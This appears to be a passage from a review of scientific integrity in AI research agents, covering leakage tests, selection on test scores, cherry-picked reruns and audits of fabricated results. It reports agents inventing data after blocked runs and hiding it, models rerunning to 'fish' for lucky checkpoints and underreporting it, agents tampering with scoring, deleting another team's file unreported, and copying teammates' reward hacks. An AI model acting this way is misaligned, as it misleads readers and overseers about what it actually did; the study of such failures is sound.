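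Picking easy datasets may not have made it easier for the AI Scientist to claim an advance. A high existing score leaves little room for improvement, so a researcher with that aim might prefer a harder dataset. The system may have treated high scores as a sign of a good benchmark. Agent Laboratory's habit of choosing datasets by their position in a list is stranger, and probably few human researchers would do the same.

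The order in which measures were listed also mattered. Luo and colleagues defined two equally reasonable versions of accuracy, one giving more weight to examples with many different shapes and the other to examples with many different colours. They then corrupted some of the test labels so that one measure came out worse than the other, and looked for systems that reported only the better one.

Agent Laboratory reported only the shape-weighted measure in all 20 runs where the instructions listed it first, including the ten where it was less flattering than the colour-weighted measure. When the colour-weighted measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three it reported only the shape-weighted measure, which was more flattering in those runs, but three runs are too few to show much. The AI Scientist v2 reported both measures in 22 of 40 runs and neither in 16, where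 it used others, such as the training loss. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system picked measures to look good. The systems' choices were arbitrary, which is probably less harmful than human cherry-picking because arbitrary choices don't consistently make results look better.

### Leakage, and the data that agents made themselves

To test for leakage, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random, either in the validation and test data only or in the training data as well, without telling the systems. No pattern in the shapes can predict a random flip, so if 20% of the test labels are wrong, a model that has learned the hidden rule perfectly will score 80%. A score well above that suggests the model has seen the test labels.

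Neither system leaked data in this sense in any of its 20 runs. But five runs of The AI Scientist v2 reported scores above the ceiling, three of them exactly 100%. The code showed that in all five, the system had replaced the supplied dataset with a sample of it or with new data that it had generated, and its papers did not always mention this. Agent Laboratory also changed the dataset in two runs. In one it used only part of the data and scored 71.0% against a ceiling of 70%. In the other it generated its own data, noting in its logs that this would make training faster, and scored 66.0%. Neither paper disclosed the change.

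A method can score slightly above the ceiling by luck if its test sample happens to contain fewer flipped labels. A perfect score almost certainly means that the test data had no flipped labels, so the benchmark's data had been replaced with something else. The test was not designed to detect this kind of substitution, which may be worse than leakage because a leaked test set at least contains the right data. Readers of these papers would believe that the method had solved a benchmark it was never tested on. Agents also substitute invented data when something blocks a run.

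The absence of ordinary leakage in 40 runs is encouraging but limited evidence, since it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7% at 95% confidence. Comparing scores with the ceiling can also miss leakage when the model is weak. Seven of Agent Laboratory's runs scored below 54%, barely better than guessing. A leak could have raised any of those scores by ten points without bringing it near the ceiling, and only reading the code would reveal it.

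More important, the agents had few opportunities to leak data. Their dataset came complete, balanced and already split into training, validation and test sets. Many of the leaks that Kapoor and Narayanan catalogued arise while a researcher is filling in missing values, choosing input variables or deciding which records go into which set. The high leakage counts for humans come from that kind of work, so these results don't show that agents are more careful than people. A fair test would give both groups a messy dataset, such as the civil-war data, and compare how often each processes the training and test sets together.

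### Selection on test scores

Both systems try several versions of an experiment and then choose one to develop or report. Agent Laboratory scores each version from 0 to 1, while The AI Scientist v2 compares all the versions and picks the most promising. In both systems, the language model that chooses can see the test results. This breaks the rule that researchers use test data only at the end, and Luo and colleagues wanted to know whether seeing the results changed the choice.

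They took 20 research projects and found five versions of the experiment in each whose training, validation and test scores all gave the same ranking. They then made a second copy in which they reversed the test scores and left everything else alone, so that the best version on training and validation now had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would choose in the same way both times. Each system made 200 choices in each condition:

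| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 never chose the lowest-ranked version when the scores agreed, but chose it almost half the time when that version had the best test score. Agent Laboratory also chose it more often in the second case, but the increase was smaller.

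This is good evidence that test scores influence the choice, but it doesn't measure how much they inflate the published results, because the reversal is artificial. In real projects the validation and test scores mostly agree, so choosing by either gives a similar result. The inflation comes from cases where several versions are about equally good and one happens to get a higher test score.

The cause also differs from the usual human one. A researcher who picks the version with the best test score has normally learned not to, but does it anyway or fails to notice. In these systems, the designers passed the test results to the component that picks the version, so the error can recur in every project the system runs. The error is also easy to remove. The framework in *FML-bench* (2026), a benchmark of 18 machine learning research tasks, picks the version with the best validation score and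 runs the test once, after the agent has used up its steps. TasteVal has a similar safeguard. An agent can still overfit the validation data under such a design, but the final test will expose it.

### What an auditor can see

Papers that select results in this way look normal. To measure how much execution logs and code help in detecting the four faults, Luo and colleagues built a set of 200 projects for each fault, half with it and half without. Some faults were rare or absent in the systems' real output, so the researchers planted these by hand. For leakage, they changed the code so that the training data included the test data, and altered the logs to match. A language model then judged each project, once from the paper alone and once with the logs and code as well.

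| Fault | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy from paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of measures | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| **Overall** | **51.4%** | **74.0%** |

Given only the paper, this auditor did little better than guessing. (*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* gives somewhat higher figures for the same research, perhaps from a different version.) Logs and code helped most with detecting leakage, which happens in the code.

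An accuracy of 74% is still too low for an auditor that works alone. With the full record, it caught 78.3% of the faulty projects and wrongly flagged 30.0% of the sound ones. If one project in ten were faulty, it would rightly flag about 8 of every 100 projects and wrongly flag 27, so only about a quarter of its flags would be correct. The auditor was a small 2025 model, and newer ones may well do better. But they should still do better with the full record than without it, because even a perfect reader can't find unsuccessful runs that a paper omits.

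### The best of many runs

Agents also select results when their software isn't designed to make them do so. The clearest case comes from InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time each to invent a technique for improving a language model after its main training. They compared the results with the gain that human researchers had achieved in a recent paper that neither model had seen.

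Both models struggled and then repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good score. The transcripts show that they knew this would falsely raise their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model during training). In its write-up, it mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, while Sol did not mention its own. Without the lucky scores, Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's brought 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, or 15% once Owen and Bye allowed for how much it slowed training.

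These results come from one task and two models, both of which have newer successors. Owen and Bye don't claim to know whether the models were cheating, confused or behaving incoherently. They compared the agents with the human paper only on the size of the gain, so the two cases of undisclosed reruns can't be compared with a human rate.

The effect of such reruns is easy to calculate. Suppose that a new method does nothing, and that scores vary between runs with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.5 points. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of $k$ runs will exceed the true average by an expected

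$$E_k = \sigma \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, k \, \varphi(x) \, \Phi(x)^{k-1} \, dx$$

Here $\varphi(x)$ is the density of the standard normal distribution at $x$, and $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a single run falls below $x$. The formula weights each possible value of the best run by the chance that one run lands there and the other $k-1$ fall below it. The factor $k$ appears because any of the runs could be the best.

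| Number of runs | Expected gain from reporting the best | Chance that the best run shows a gain of at least 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.42 points | 7% |
| 10 | 0.77 points | 21% |
| 100 | 1.25 points | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1.62 points | nearly 100% |

A useless method therefore gains about 0.8 points with ten runs and about 1.25 with a hundred. The chance of a false discovery grows much faster than the gain. If a researcher counts one point as an advance, a single run will produce a false advance about once in 44 attempts, and the best of a hundred runs will do so nine times out of ten.

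Averaging over seeds reduces the bias. If each of ten variants gets five runs and the researcher compares the averages, the standard deviation drops to 0.22 points and the expected gain of the best variant to 0.34. The bias disappears if the researcher reruns the winner with fresh seeds and reports only the new scores.

Humans also report results selectively when the stakes are high enough. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models based on users' votes. A few companies could test several variants privately and withdraw scores they did not like. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing its Llama 4 models. If 27 variants were equally good, the highest score would be about two standard deviations above their common average by luck alone.

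Meta's variants presumably did differ in quality, so picking the best of them was a sensible way to develop a product. But the winner's score on the test used to pick it is no longer a fair estimate of how good it is. Picking the best of the reruns in InnovationEval is harder to justify, because nearly identical runs differ little in real quality. In both cases, the reader sees one score and doesn't learn how many others there were.

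Even researchers who disclose everything can find it hard to tell how much of a score is luck. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) used an automatic search to find reward signals for reinforcement learning. It selected three finalists by their scores on three seeds per task, then tested them on ten new ones. All three scored lower, with the top one falling from 0.707 to 0.587, as expected if luck had helped them win. But three finalists from a purely random search all scored higher on their new seeds, by 0.022 to 0.108, which selection by luck does not predict. The paper suggests that the new seeds may simply have differed from the old ones.

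Besides lucky reruns, there are other ways to raise a score without improving the method. *MLS-Bench* (2026) limits the size of the models that agents may submit. Without the limit, agents could get higher scores just by making the model bigger, although this did not consistently raise the average. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) classified 252 solutions by agents to AI research problems and found only three (1.2%) with a new approach that survived manual review. Agents that departed from standard techniques were more likely to exploit a loophole in the evaluation than to find a valid new method.

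### Whether cheap reruns make the error larger

Using an agent saves labour but not computing power. A training run that needs a thousand processor-hours needs them whoever starts it, so agents are no better able than human researchers to repeat large experiments. Agents do have an advantage with small experiments, where the researcher's patience may be the main limit. In the evaluation by Beel and colleagues, the language-model fees came to about $6 per manuscript.

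If a person gives up after ten tries and an agent goes on to a hundred, the false gain in the example above would rise from about 0.8 to 1.25 points, or by roughly 60%. That makes the problem larger but hardly new in kind, and people may not stop at ten tries. Papers seldom report how many runs were tried, and the Llama 4 case shows that a well-funded company can try many. It is not known how often humans make this error, so the size of any gap between humans and agents is also unknown.

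In a long series of experiments, an agent may also build on results that it mistook for improvements. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined logs of agents that were trying to speed up the training of a small language model. Later experiments built on 91% of the results that the agents interpreted as improvements, but only 16% of those results beat the best so far. In a set of hardware-design tasks, later experiments built on 52%, and 29% beat the best so far. Some of these interpretations may be defensible, since a result can improve on the previous attempt without beating the best one. Still, 16% is very low, and an agent that works unsupervised for days has time to follow a bad lead. Nobody has scored human researchers' notebooks in the same way.

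An agent can still improve when some of the changes it keeps are false wins. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) studied agents that modify themselves and keep a change if it raises their score on a benchmark they reuse. The study compared eight rules for deciding which changes to keep and checked the outcome on separate data. In one run, the simple rule of taking the best score accepted 14 changes, three of them false, and the agent improved by 7.06 percentage points. In the same run, a strict statistical correction for multiple tests accepted no changes, so the agent did not improve, while the paper's own rule accepted four changes, none of them false. Over 30 runs, the average improvement was 7.04 points with the simple rule, 2.35 with the strict correction and 7.02 with the paper's own rule.

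An engineer who only wants a better system can tolerate some changes that falsely appear to help, as long as the real improvements outweigh them. Such mistakes are less acceptable in a scientific paper, because its readers want to know whether a particular change works. A false claim about one component is an error even if the whole system has improved.

Agents also make it easier to select between papers. Someone could have an agent write a hundred papers on a hundred ideas and submit the one with the most impressive result. Even if every paper reported all its runs, the submitted one would tend to overstate its effect. Checking that paper's logs would not reveal the problem, because the missing information is in the other 99. Human researchers also leave disappointing projects unpublished, but a human group needs years to produce that many papers, while FARS needed less than three weeks.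 Its developers kept the weak papers in the collection, but a researcher trying to advance their career might leave them out.

The ease of rerunning experiments also makes selective reporting easier to prevent. An agent that can run an experiment a hundred times to find a lucky score can check that score with ten new runs. Agents can also record every run automatically, which few people do, so a reviewer with the logs can count the attempts and correct for them. In 2025, Beel and colleagues proposed that papers written by AI should come with such logs, including those of abandoned runs.

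Better models alone may not solve the problem. The AI company Prime Intellect had several models compete to speed up the training of a small language model, and found large differences in how carefully they ran experiments and how they interpreted noisy results. Fable 5 was one of the two that did far better than the rest. It was also the model that searched for checkpoints that scored well by chance in InnovationEval, so a lack of skill is unlikely to fully explain that behavior.

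## Fabricated and substituted results

When a dataset won't download or a program keeps crashing, AI research agents sometimes make up values so that the work can continue, then present the outcome as a measurement in the finished paper. People cite this more often than any other error as typical of agents. In the largest audit so far, about 8% of the results in 144 AI-written papers were made up this way. The audit's own figure for fabricated results is much higher, at 21.2%. The audit found no results made up this way in the papers by FARS, the newest system in the sample. Nobody has run the same audit on papers by humans.

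### How a placeholder becomes a result

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) contains 201 open-ended research tasks from machine learning workshops. Claude Code, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carried out the experiments for ten of them. In eight of the ten, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data.

In the execution logs, fabrication tended to follow a runtime error or a missing software package that the agent couldn't get past. The agent then generated simulated results, which were used in the rest of the project as if the experiment had worked. Telling the agent not to fabricate results did not reliably prevent this.

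The 80% figure is easy to overinterpret because it refers to tasks, not individual results, and comes from only ten tasks that the researchers picked by hand. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. An AI judge with access to the code and logs flagged the cases, though human experts who reviewed the papers caught some of the same ones from the text alone. One expert noticed that random sampling had scored 0.65 on a test where it should have scored about 0.5.

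Sometimes the code still contains the placeholder results. *FABSCORE* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the audit of 144 papers, describes a paper that reports a success rate of 85.5%, plus or minus 4.5 points. The paper defines success as the share of episodes that reach the goal within a step limit, but its evaluation script doesn't count episodes. The script adds random noise to a fixed value of 0.85, which also produces a realistic-looking spread. Another paper reports that its method beat existing ones by 15 to 30% on real datasets, but its code contains the scores as fixed numbers, with a comment that the data is synthetic and for demonstration.

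In *SciIntegrity-Bench*, Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) gave agents a task that required calling another company's language model, but did not provide the API key. Qwen wrote a fake reply, complete with a message ID and usage statistics, then analysed it in a report that did not mention the substitution. In another task, Claude 4.6 Sonnet received a file of machine sensor readings that contained nine column headings and no data. It reported loading 2,400 rows, gave an average bearing temperature, named four machines that were not in the file, and drew up a maintenance schedule for them.

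A model's answer can also report a run that never happened. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) searched stored answers for statements that a computer had run a calculation and returned a result. The search flagged 26 answers, and two experts confirmed that no such run had taken place in ten of them. The search matched only certain wordings, so ten is a minimum, and the audit doesn't estimate how often this happens.

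### Pressure to finish and other explanations

Yang and colleagues ran the only controlled test of whether pressure causes misconduct. They built 33 tasks that no agent could complete honestly, each with an obstacle such as an empty file. The right response was to stop and explain why, and the agents had a command for doing so. Seven models from early 2026 attempted every task. The researchers judged 36 of the 231 runs (15.6%) to be misconduct. The number per model ranged from one for Claude 4.6 Sonnet to 12 for Kimi 2.5 Pro. Their headline figure of 34.2% also includes runs with poor methods but no misconduct.

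To test the effect of pressure, the researchers used the three tasks with missing data. The standard instructions forbade the agent to stop, ask for clarification or report failure before the report was complete. In a second condition, the researchers deleted those lines and left the task unchanged. Each of the seven models did each task three times in each condition, for 63 runs per condition.

Agents finished the report using invented data in 36 runs with the pressure and 35 without it, but they hid the invention in 13 runs with the pressure and 2 without it. According to the paper's text, every model invented data in all three tasks, but the paper's own counts come to only about 12 of 21 runs per round.

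The chance $p$ that an agent reports a hidden substitute can be split into three parts:

$$p = b \times s \times u$$

Here $b$ is the chance that something blocks the experiment, $s$ is the chance that a blocked agent substitutes invented material, and $u$ is the chance that it then fails to disclose the substitution. Yang and colleagues made every task impossible, so $b$ was 1. When they removed the pressure, $s$ barely changed, from 0.57 to 0.56, but $u$ fell from 0.36 to 0.06. The chance of an undisclosed substitution, $p$, therefore fell from 21% to 3%.

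Models mostly did the same thing in all three rounds, so each condition has closer to 21 independent observations than 63, and none of the three tasks was about machine learning. But the fall from 13 to 2 is large, and it appeared in every round. Instructions that forbid an agent to give up probably make it more likely to hide what it has done.

Weak coding ability is a rival explanation, but it mostly affects $b$. An agent that can repair a broken software package doesn't have to choose between stopping and making up a result. Chen, Zhao and colleagues favour this explanation for many of the faults in their audit, because the agents seemed to take shortcuts when an idea was too complex to implement. Weak coding can't explain $s$, though. The models invented sensor readings in more than half of the runs, even though the file was empty and no coding skill could have recovered readings from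 it.

Yang and colleagues attribute the rest to training. Companies train language models on ratings of their answers, and raters tend to prefer a finished answer to a refusal, so a model may learn to treat stopping as failure. This would explain why removing the pressure hardly changed $s$. It would also explain why the misconduct did not extend to the 42 runs that gave the models an incentive to peek at test data or report only flattering measures. The absence of misconduct in those runs agrees with what Luo and colleagues found. Models seem to have learned the explicit rules of data analysis better than when to stop.

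However, the evidence for the training explanation is indirect, because Yang and colleagues did not compare models trained with different rewards. The tasks still included a request for a full report after the researchers deleted the pressure lines, so some pressure remained in both conditions.

Lost context is a fourth possible explanation. The comment about demonstration data suggests that the numbers began as an honest placeholder. If one agent writes the code and another writes the paper, or if a single agent forgets the early part of a long session, the paper may never mention this. A model may also fill in what it doesn't remember instead of saying that it doesn't know. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports a case from September 2026 in which Claude Fable 5 was helping with the paper. The model presented accurate tables from the result files, but it misdescribed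 the purpose of one script, denied that the study had a feature it did have, and based a criticism on a structure it had not checked. When the author challenged it, the model replied, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." This is one anecdote, but blocked experiments and weak coding don't explain it, because no dataset was missing and nothing had crashed.

The design of FARS addresses several of these causes. Tang and colleagues restrict its ideas to experiments that need no human labelling and fit a fixed computing budget. The main machine learning software is preinstalled, and the agents look for available models and datasets before they write an execution plan. All of this should lower $b$. FARS also writes up negative results, so an agent has less reason to invent a success when a hypothesis fails. The surrounding software checks that the expected outputs exist, because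 Tang and colleagues did not want to rely on an agent's own account. They have not tested the effect of removing each feature, so nobody knows which ones matter.

### The FabScore audit

FabScore checks a paper against its code. A coding agent, in this case Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, works through four stages. In the first, it extracts every numerical result from the tables and the results section, plus a label for each figure, and treats each one as a claim. In the second, it reads the code and any stored logs and looks for a clear conflict or a clear confirmation. If reading alone doesn't settle a claim, the agent runs the code in the third stage. In the last stage it gives each claim one of six verdicts:

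- **Verified:** the code, the logs or a new run support the claim.
- **Data fabrication:** the code uses different data from the data that the paper describes.
- **Experiment fabrication:** the code carries out a different procedure from the one that the paper describes.
- **Result fabrication:** the data and procedure match the paper, but the number doesn't.
- **No code files:** nothing in the files relates to the claim.
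- **Insufficient evidence:** there is some relevant material, but not enough to decide.

A claim with several faults gets only one verdict. Data faults take precedence over experiment faults, which take precedence over result faults. A miscopied number from an experiment on invented data therefore counts only as data fabrication.

Few of the flags are false alarms. Six researchers with experience in AI checked the flags on 30 of the papers and confirmed 142 of 144, a precision of 98.6%. They didn't search for faults that the tool had missed, so Chen, Zhao and colleagues couldn't measure its recall. Recall may be low, however. When the team used OpenAI's Codex as the checking agent on the same 30 papers, Codex raised 337 flags, and the experts confirmed 270. If the papers contain at least 270 real faults, Claude Code found at most 53% of them. At that recall, the true share of faulty claims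 in the whole audit would be around 40%, not 21.2%. This is a rough estimate, since the two agents may have divided the papers into claims differently.

The 144 papers contain 6,978 claims. The AI Scientist, MLR-Agent (the system built for MLR-Bench) and FARS wrote 90 of the papers without human help. The other 54 papers are submissions to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference that required an AI as the main author but allowed people to contribute.

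| Source | Papers | Claims | Verified | Unverifiable | Faulty | Papers with any fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (2024) | 30 | 1,271 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent (2025) | 30 | 530 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted (2025) | 27 | 2,438 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected (2025) | 27 | 1,387 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
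| FARS (2026) | 30 | 1,352 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| **All** | **144** | **6,978** | **50.0%** | **28.8%** | **21.2%** | **47.9%** |

The accepted conference papers had a much lower share of faulty claims than the rejected ones, partly because over two-thirds of the accepted papers' claims were unverifiable. Among the claims that the tool could decide, 37% were faulty in the accepted papers and 64% in the rejected ones, which is a smaller margin. An author can lower any rate of this kind by releasing less code, because fewer claims can then be checked.

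Some kind of fault appeared in 15 of MLR-Agent's 30 papers, compared with 8 of 10 in the original study of the system. The two results are compatible because the original study's sample was so small.

FARS had about five faulty claims in 30 papers, all of them numbers that conflicted with its own results. In one case the paper reports a difference of about 10 percentage points where the results file has 2.2. The tool detected no invented data or simulated experiments, but with only 30 papers checked, the true share of FARS papers with a detectable substitution could still be as high as about 10%. Chen, Zhao and colleagues suggest that better models and the more elaborate arrangement of agents explain the absence of such cases. The audit can't separate these causes from other differences between the sources, which also vary in their topics, in how much code they started from and in how well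 they keep records.

The human reviewers of FARS were much more critical, and described an integrity problem in 44.0% of their reviews. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the FabScore result, because FabScore only checks whether the reported numbers and figures match the code, while the reviewers could object to anything from an overstated conclusion to a missing comparison.

AI reviewers at the Agents4Science conference rarely noticed the faults that FabScore found. Their reviews raised a concern about 13.8% of the 1,027 faulty claims in the conference papers. The rate was highest for data fabrication, at 51.9%, and lowest for experiment fabrication, at 10.2%. Most of the reviews that caught something had spotted a contradiction within the paper, and only 4.1% had compared the text with the code.

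### What the audit counts as fabrication

In ordinary use, fabrication means making something up. FabScore's definition is much wider and covers any mismatch between the paper and the code, whatever the cause. Chen, Zhao and colleagues had a language model sort the 1,479 faulty claims by their most common causes. They report the causes as percentages within each type of fabrication, and converting these into numbers of claims gives approximately the following:

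| Cause | Type in FabScore | Claims | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated or hardcoded values replace part of the experiment | Experiment | 524 | 7.5% |
| Mock data replaces the real dataset | Data | 64 | 0.9% |
| A formula or measure gives wrong values | Experiment | 282 | 4.0% |
| Steps differ from the paper's description | Experiment | 221 | 3.2% |
| The number conflicts with stored logs or files | Result | 177 | 2.5% |
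| The named model or dataset was unavailable | Experiment | 45 | 0.6% |
| A bug makes the code run incorrectly | Experiment | 41 | 0.6% |
| Other or unclassified | All three | 125 | 1.8% |
| **Total** | | **1,479** | **21.2%** |

Only the first two rows clearly describe substitution. They cover 588 claims, which is 40% of the faults and 8.4% of all claims. A few of the unavailable models and unclassified cases may also be substitutions. Wrong formulas, altered steps and bugs account for another 544 claims. If a human had made those errors, most people would call them bugs or sloppy descriptions rather than misconduct.

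The recount is only as reliable as the labels it uses. A Claude model found the faults, proposed the list of causes and assigned each fault to one of them, and Chen, Zhao and colleagues don't report a human check of the causes. The experts checked the three broader types and agreed with 119 of the 142 confirmed flags. In most of the disagreements, the tool had labeled a case result fabrication and the experts labeled it experiment fabrication. A closer look at the code might therefore show that some of the conflicts with stored logs were substitutions or bugs.

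The wide definition matters even more for a comparison with people. Human papers often differ from their code too, and under FabScore's rules a single misreported learning rate could make every result from the affected scripts count as an experiment fabrication. The audit has no human control group, so nobody knows whether human papers would have a rate of 2% or 20%. Running the tool on a few dozen human papers with public code, ideally from before 2022, would be an easy way to find out and would also show how much of the 21.2% comes from the definition.

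### Few causes, many faulty numbers

The faults are concentrated in fewer papers than one would expect. The average paper in the audit has about 48 claims. If each claim had an independent 21.2% chance of being faulty, the chance that a paper had no faults at all would be

$$(1 - 0.212)^{48} \approx 0.00001$$

Practically every paper would then contain a fault. In fact, 69 of the 144 have one, and 75 have none that the tool detected.

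Some of this clustering comes from pooling very different systems. FARS alone has too few faults to show clustering, but the pattern is strong within the other sources. If the AI Scientist's faults were spread at random across papers of average length, about 99.8% of its papers would have one, but only 43.3% do. MLR-Agent is more extreme. Its roughly 270 faulty claims are all in 15 papers, half of its total. That is 18 faulty claims per affected paper, and its average paper has only 18 claims, so nearly every claim in the affected papers is faulty unless those papers are unusually long.

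The likely reason is that one substitution affects every number that depends on it. If an agent replaces a dataset with random values at the start and then reports 30 results from it, FabScore will count 30 fabrications, even though the agent made one bad decision. The 588 substituted claims probably come from far fewer decisions, perhaps a few dozen, although the audit doesn't break them down by paper.

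The paper-level rate measures how often an agent goes wrong, and is 47.9% for all faults and unknown for substitution alone. The claim-level rate is the chance that a number picked at random from these papers is faulty. Clustering also makes spot checks more useful. Rerunning three results from a paper would usually miss faults that were spread thinly, but it will probably expose the problem when most of the paper's numbers come from one faked dataset.

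### What human researchers admit to

The best-known figures on human fabrication come from surveys. *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (Fanelli, 2009) pooled earlier surveys and found that about 2% of scientists admitted to having fabricated, falsified or modified data or results at least once. Up to a third admitted to other questionable practices, such as dropping data points on a gut feeling. When asked about colleagues, about 14% of respondents said they knew of someone who had falsified data.

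A larger survey in the Netherlands produced higher figures. Gopalakrishna and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*, received answers from about 6,800 researchers in all disciplines. They estimated that 4.3% had fabricated data in the previous three years and 4.2% had falsified it. Just over half had frequently engaged in at least one questionable practice. They asked about fabrication and falsification using a randomised response method, in which chance determines whether a person answers truthfully or gives a fixed answer. This let them estimate the overall share without any single answer incriminating anyone. The method should encourage honesty, but only about a fifth of those invited took part.

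These figures are shares of people, so they can't be compared directly with a share of claims. Suppose each researcher reports 750 results in three years. If the 4.3% who fabricated did so once each, about 0.006% of all results would be fabricated. If they fabricated every result, the share would be 4.3%. The survey is compatible with both and with anything in between.

The upper end of that range is about half of the 8.4% in the FabScore papers. This suggests the AI systems of 2024 and 2025 substituted results more often than people fabricate them, but only if the survey answers are roughly honest and fabricators publish about as much as others do. The surveys also cover all of science, so the rate in machine learning could be higher or lower, and there is no comparable survey of the field. FARS is an exception among the AI systems, because the audit found no substitution there.

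Surveys count only fabrication that researchers know about and admit to, while FabScore does not require knowledge or intent. It would flag a researcher who accidentally left a test value in a script and never noticed, even though that researcher would truthfully answer no in a survey.

Gopalakrishna and colleagues found that human researchers who felt more pressure to publish were somewhat more likely to engage often in questionable practices. Those who thought that reviewers would probably detect misconduct were less likely to report committing it. These are correlations, whereas Yang and colleagues changed the pressure directly, but they suggest that pressure to finish is not a problem only for agents. Agents do seem unusual in how little pressure it takes for them to fabricate data. A person who receives an empty data file will nearly always ask for the right one because that is easier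 than inventing 2,400 rows, whereas a language model can invent them with almost no effort.

### Differences between models, and the effect of peers

The models behind the audited papers are old, except perhaps those in FARS, and current models differ enormously in how readily they cheat. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it.

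OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The release date doesn't explain the differences, because Google released Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen within a week of each other in November 2026, and they cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs. Claude Fable 5.2, a successor to the model that looked for lucky checkpoints in InnovationEval, cheated in 4.1%, as the Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

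These rates don't measure fabricated research results. A model may delete someone's file without ever inventing a dataset, or the reverse. But in both cases the agent presents a task as complete when it hasn't properly done it, so the ranking is probably informative about substitution too. The worst model's rate is almost eighty times the best model's, so an average rate for "AI agents" means very little unless the models are named.

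Agents can also pick up cheating from other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. The agents worked in teams that shared a record of their members' submissions. Cheating meant passing an automated check without solving the task. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted.

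Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. When Vaid varied only the label on the earlier submission, nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted, and most also copied one labelled as rejected. After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

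This matters because many research systems, including FARS, coordinate their agents through shared files. An agent that finds a simulated result in the workspace may mistake it for a real one because the context has been lost, or it may conclude that simulated results are acceptable. Vaid's experiments used tasks with automated checks, and nobody has repeated them with agents that write papers. If the effect carries over to those agents, flagging a substituted result in the shared record won't be enough, and the system will have to remove it before other agents see it.

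## Real numbers reported for the wrong experiment

An agent can also misreport a number without inventing it, by taking a figure from the wrong run when it writes the paper. One analysis of a benchmark from October 2026 attributes about four in five of the unsupported numbers in agents' papers to this error. The real share is probably lower, because an invented number can match something in the agent's files by chance. Human researchers misreport numbers too, but seemingly less often than most of the agents in that benchmark.

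Suppose a paper states that a new method reached an average test accuracy of 91.2% over three seeds, but the three runs scored 88.1%, 89.0% and 91.2%. The true average is 89.4%, and 91.2% is the score of a single seed. The 91.2% might instead be the score on the validation data or that of the comparison method. In each of these cases the number is misattributed, whereas it would be fabricated if no run had produced it.

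The harm depends on the mix-up. Reporting the best seed as the average adds 1.8 points, while swapping the scores of two methods can reverse the conclusion. Misattribution also overlaps with selective reporting, since an agent that deliberately picks its best seed and calls it the average has done both. FabScore's "result fabrication", which mostly consists of numbers that conflict with stored logs, probably includes a good deal of misattribution.

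### Fifteen open problems

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had nine agents each write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, producing 135 submissions. Ten scientists, nearly all with present or past ties to the US Department of Energy's national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own work and listed the conditions that a good paper would have to meet. Claude Opus 5 drafted the detailed instructions and grading criteria from these proposals, and the scientists made 112 edits. The problems come from quantum computing, plasma physics, chemistry, materials science and scientific machine learning. Only some of them are machine learning research, but all the experiments run entirely in code.

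The agents received the original paper, its code and data, and the full list of conditions, including the rule that every number must trace back to a log. They had internet access, no time limit and, for six of the problems, eight high-end graphics processors. If an agent stopped early, the software restarted it up to five times, until the agent judged its work complete.

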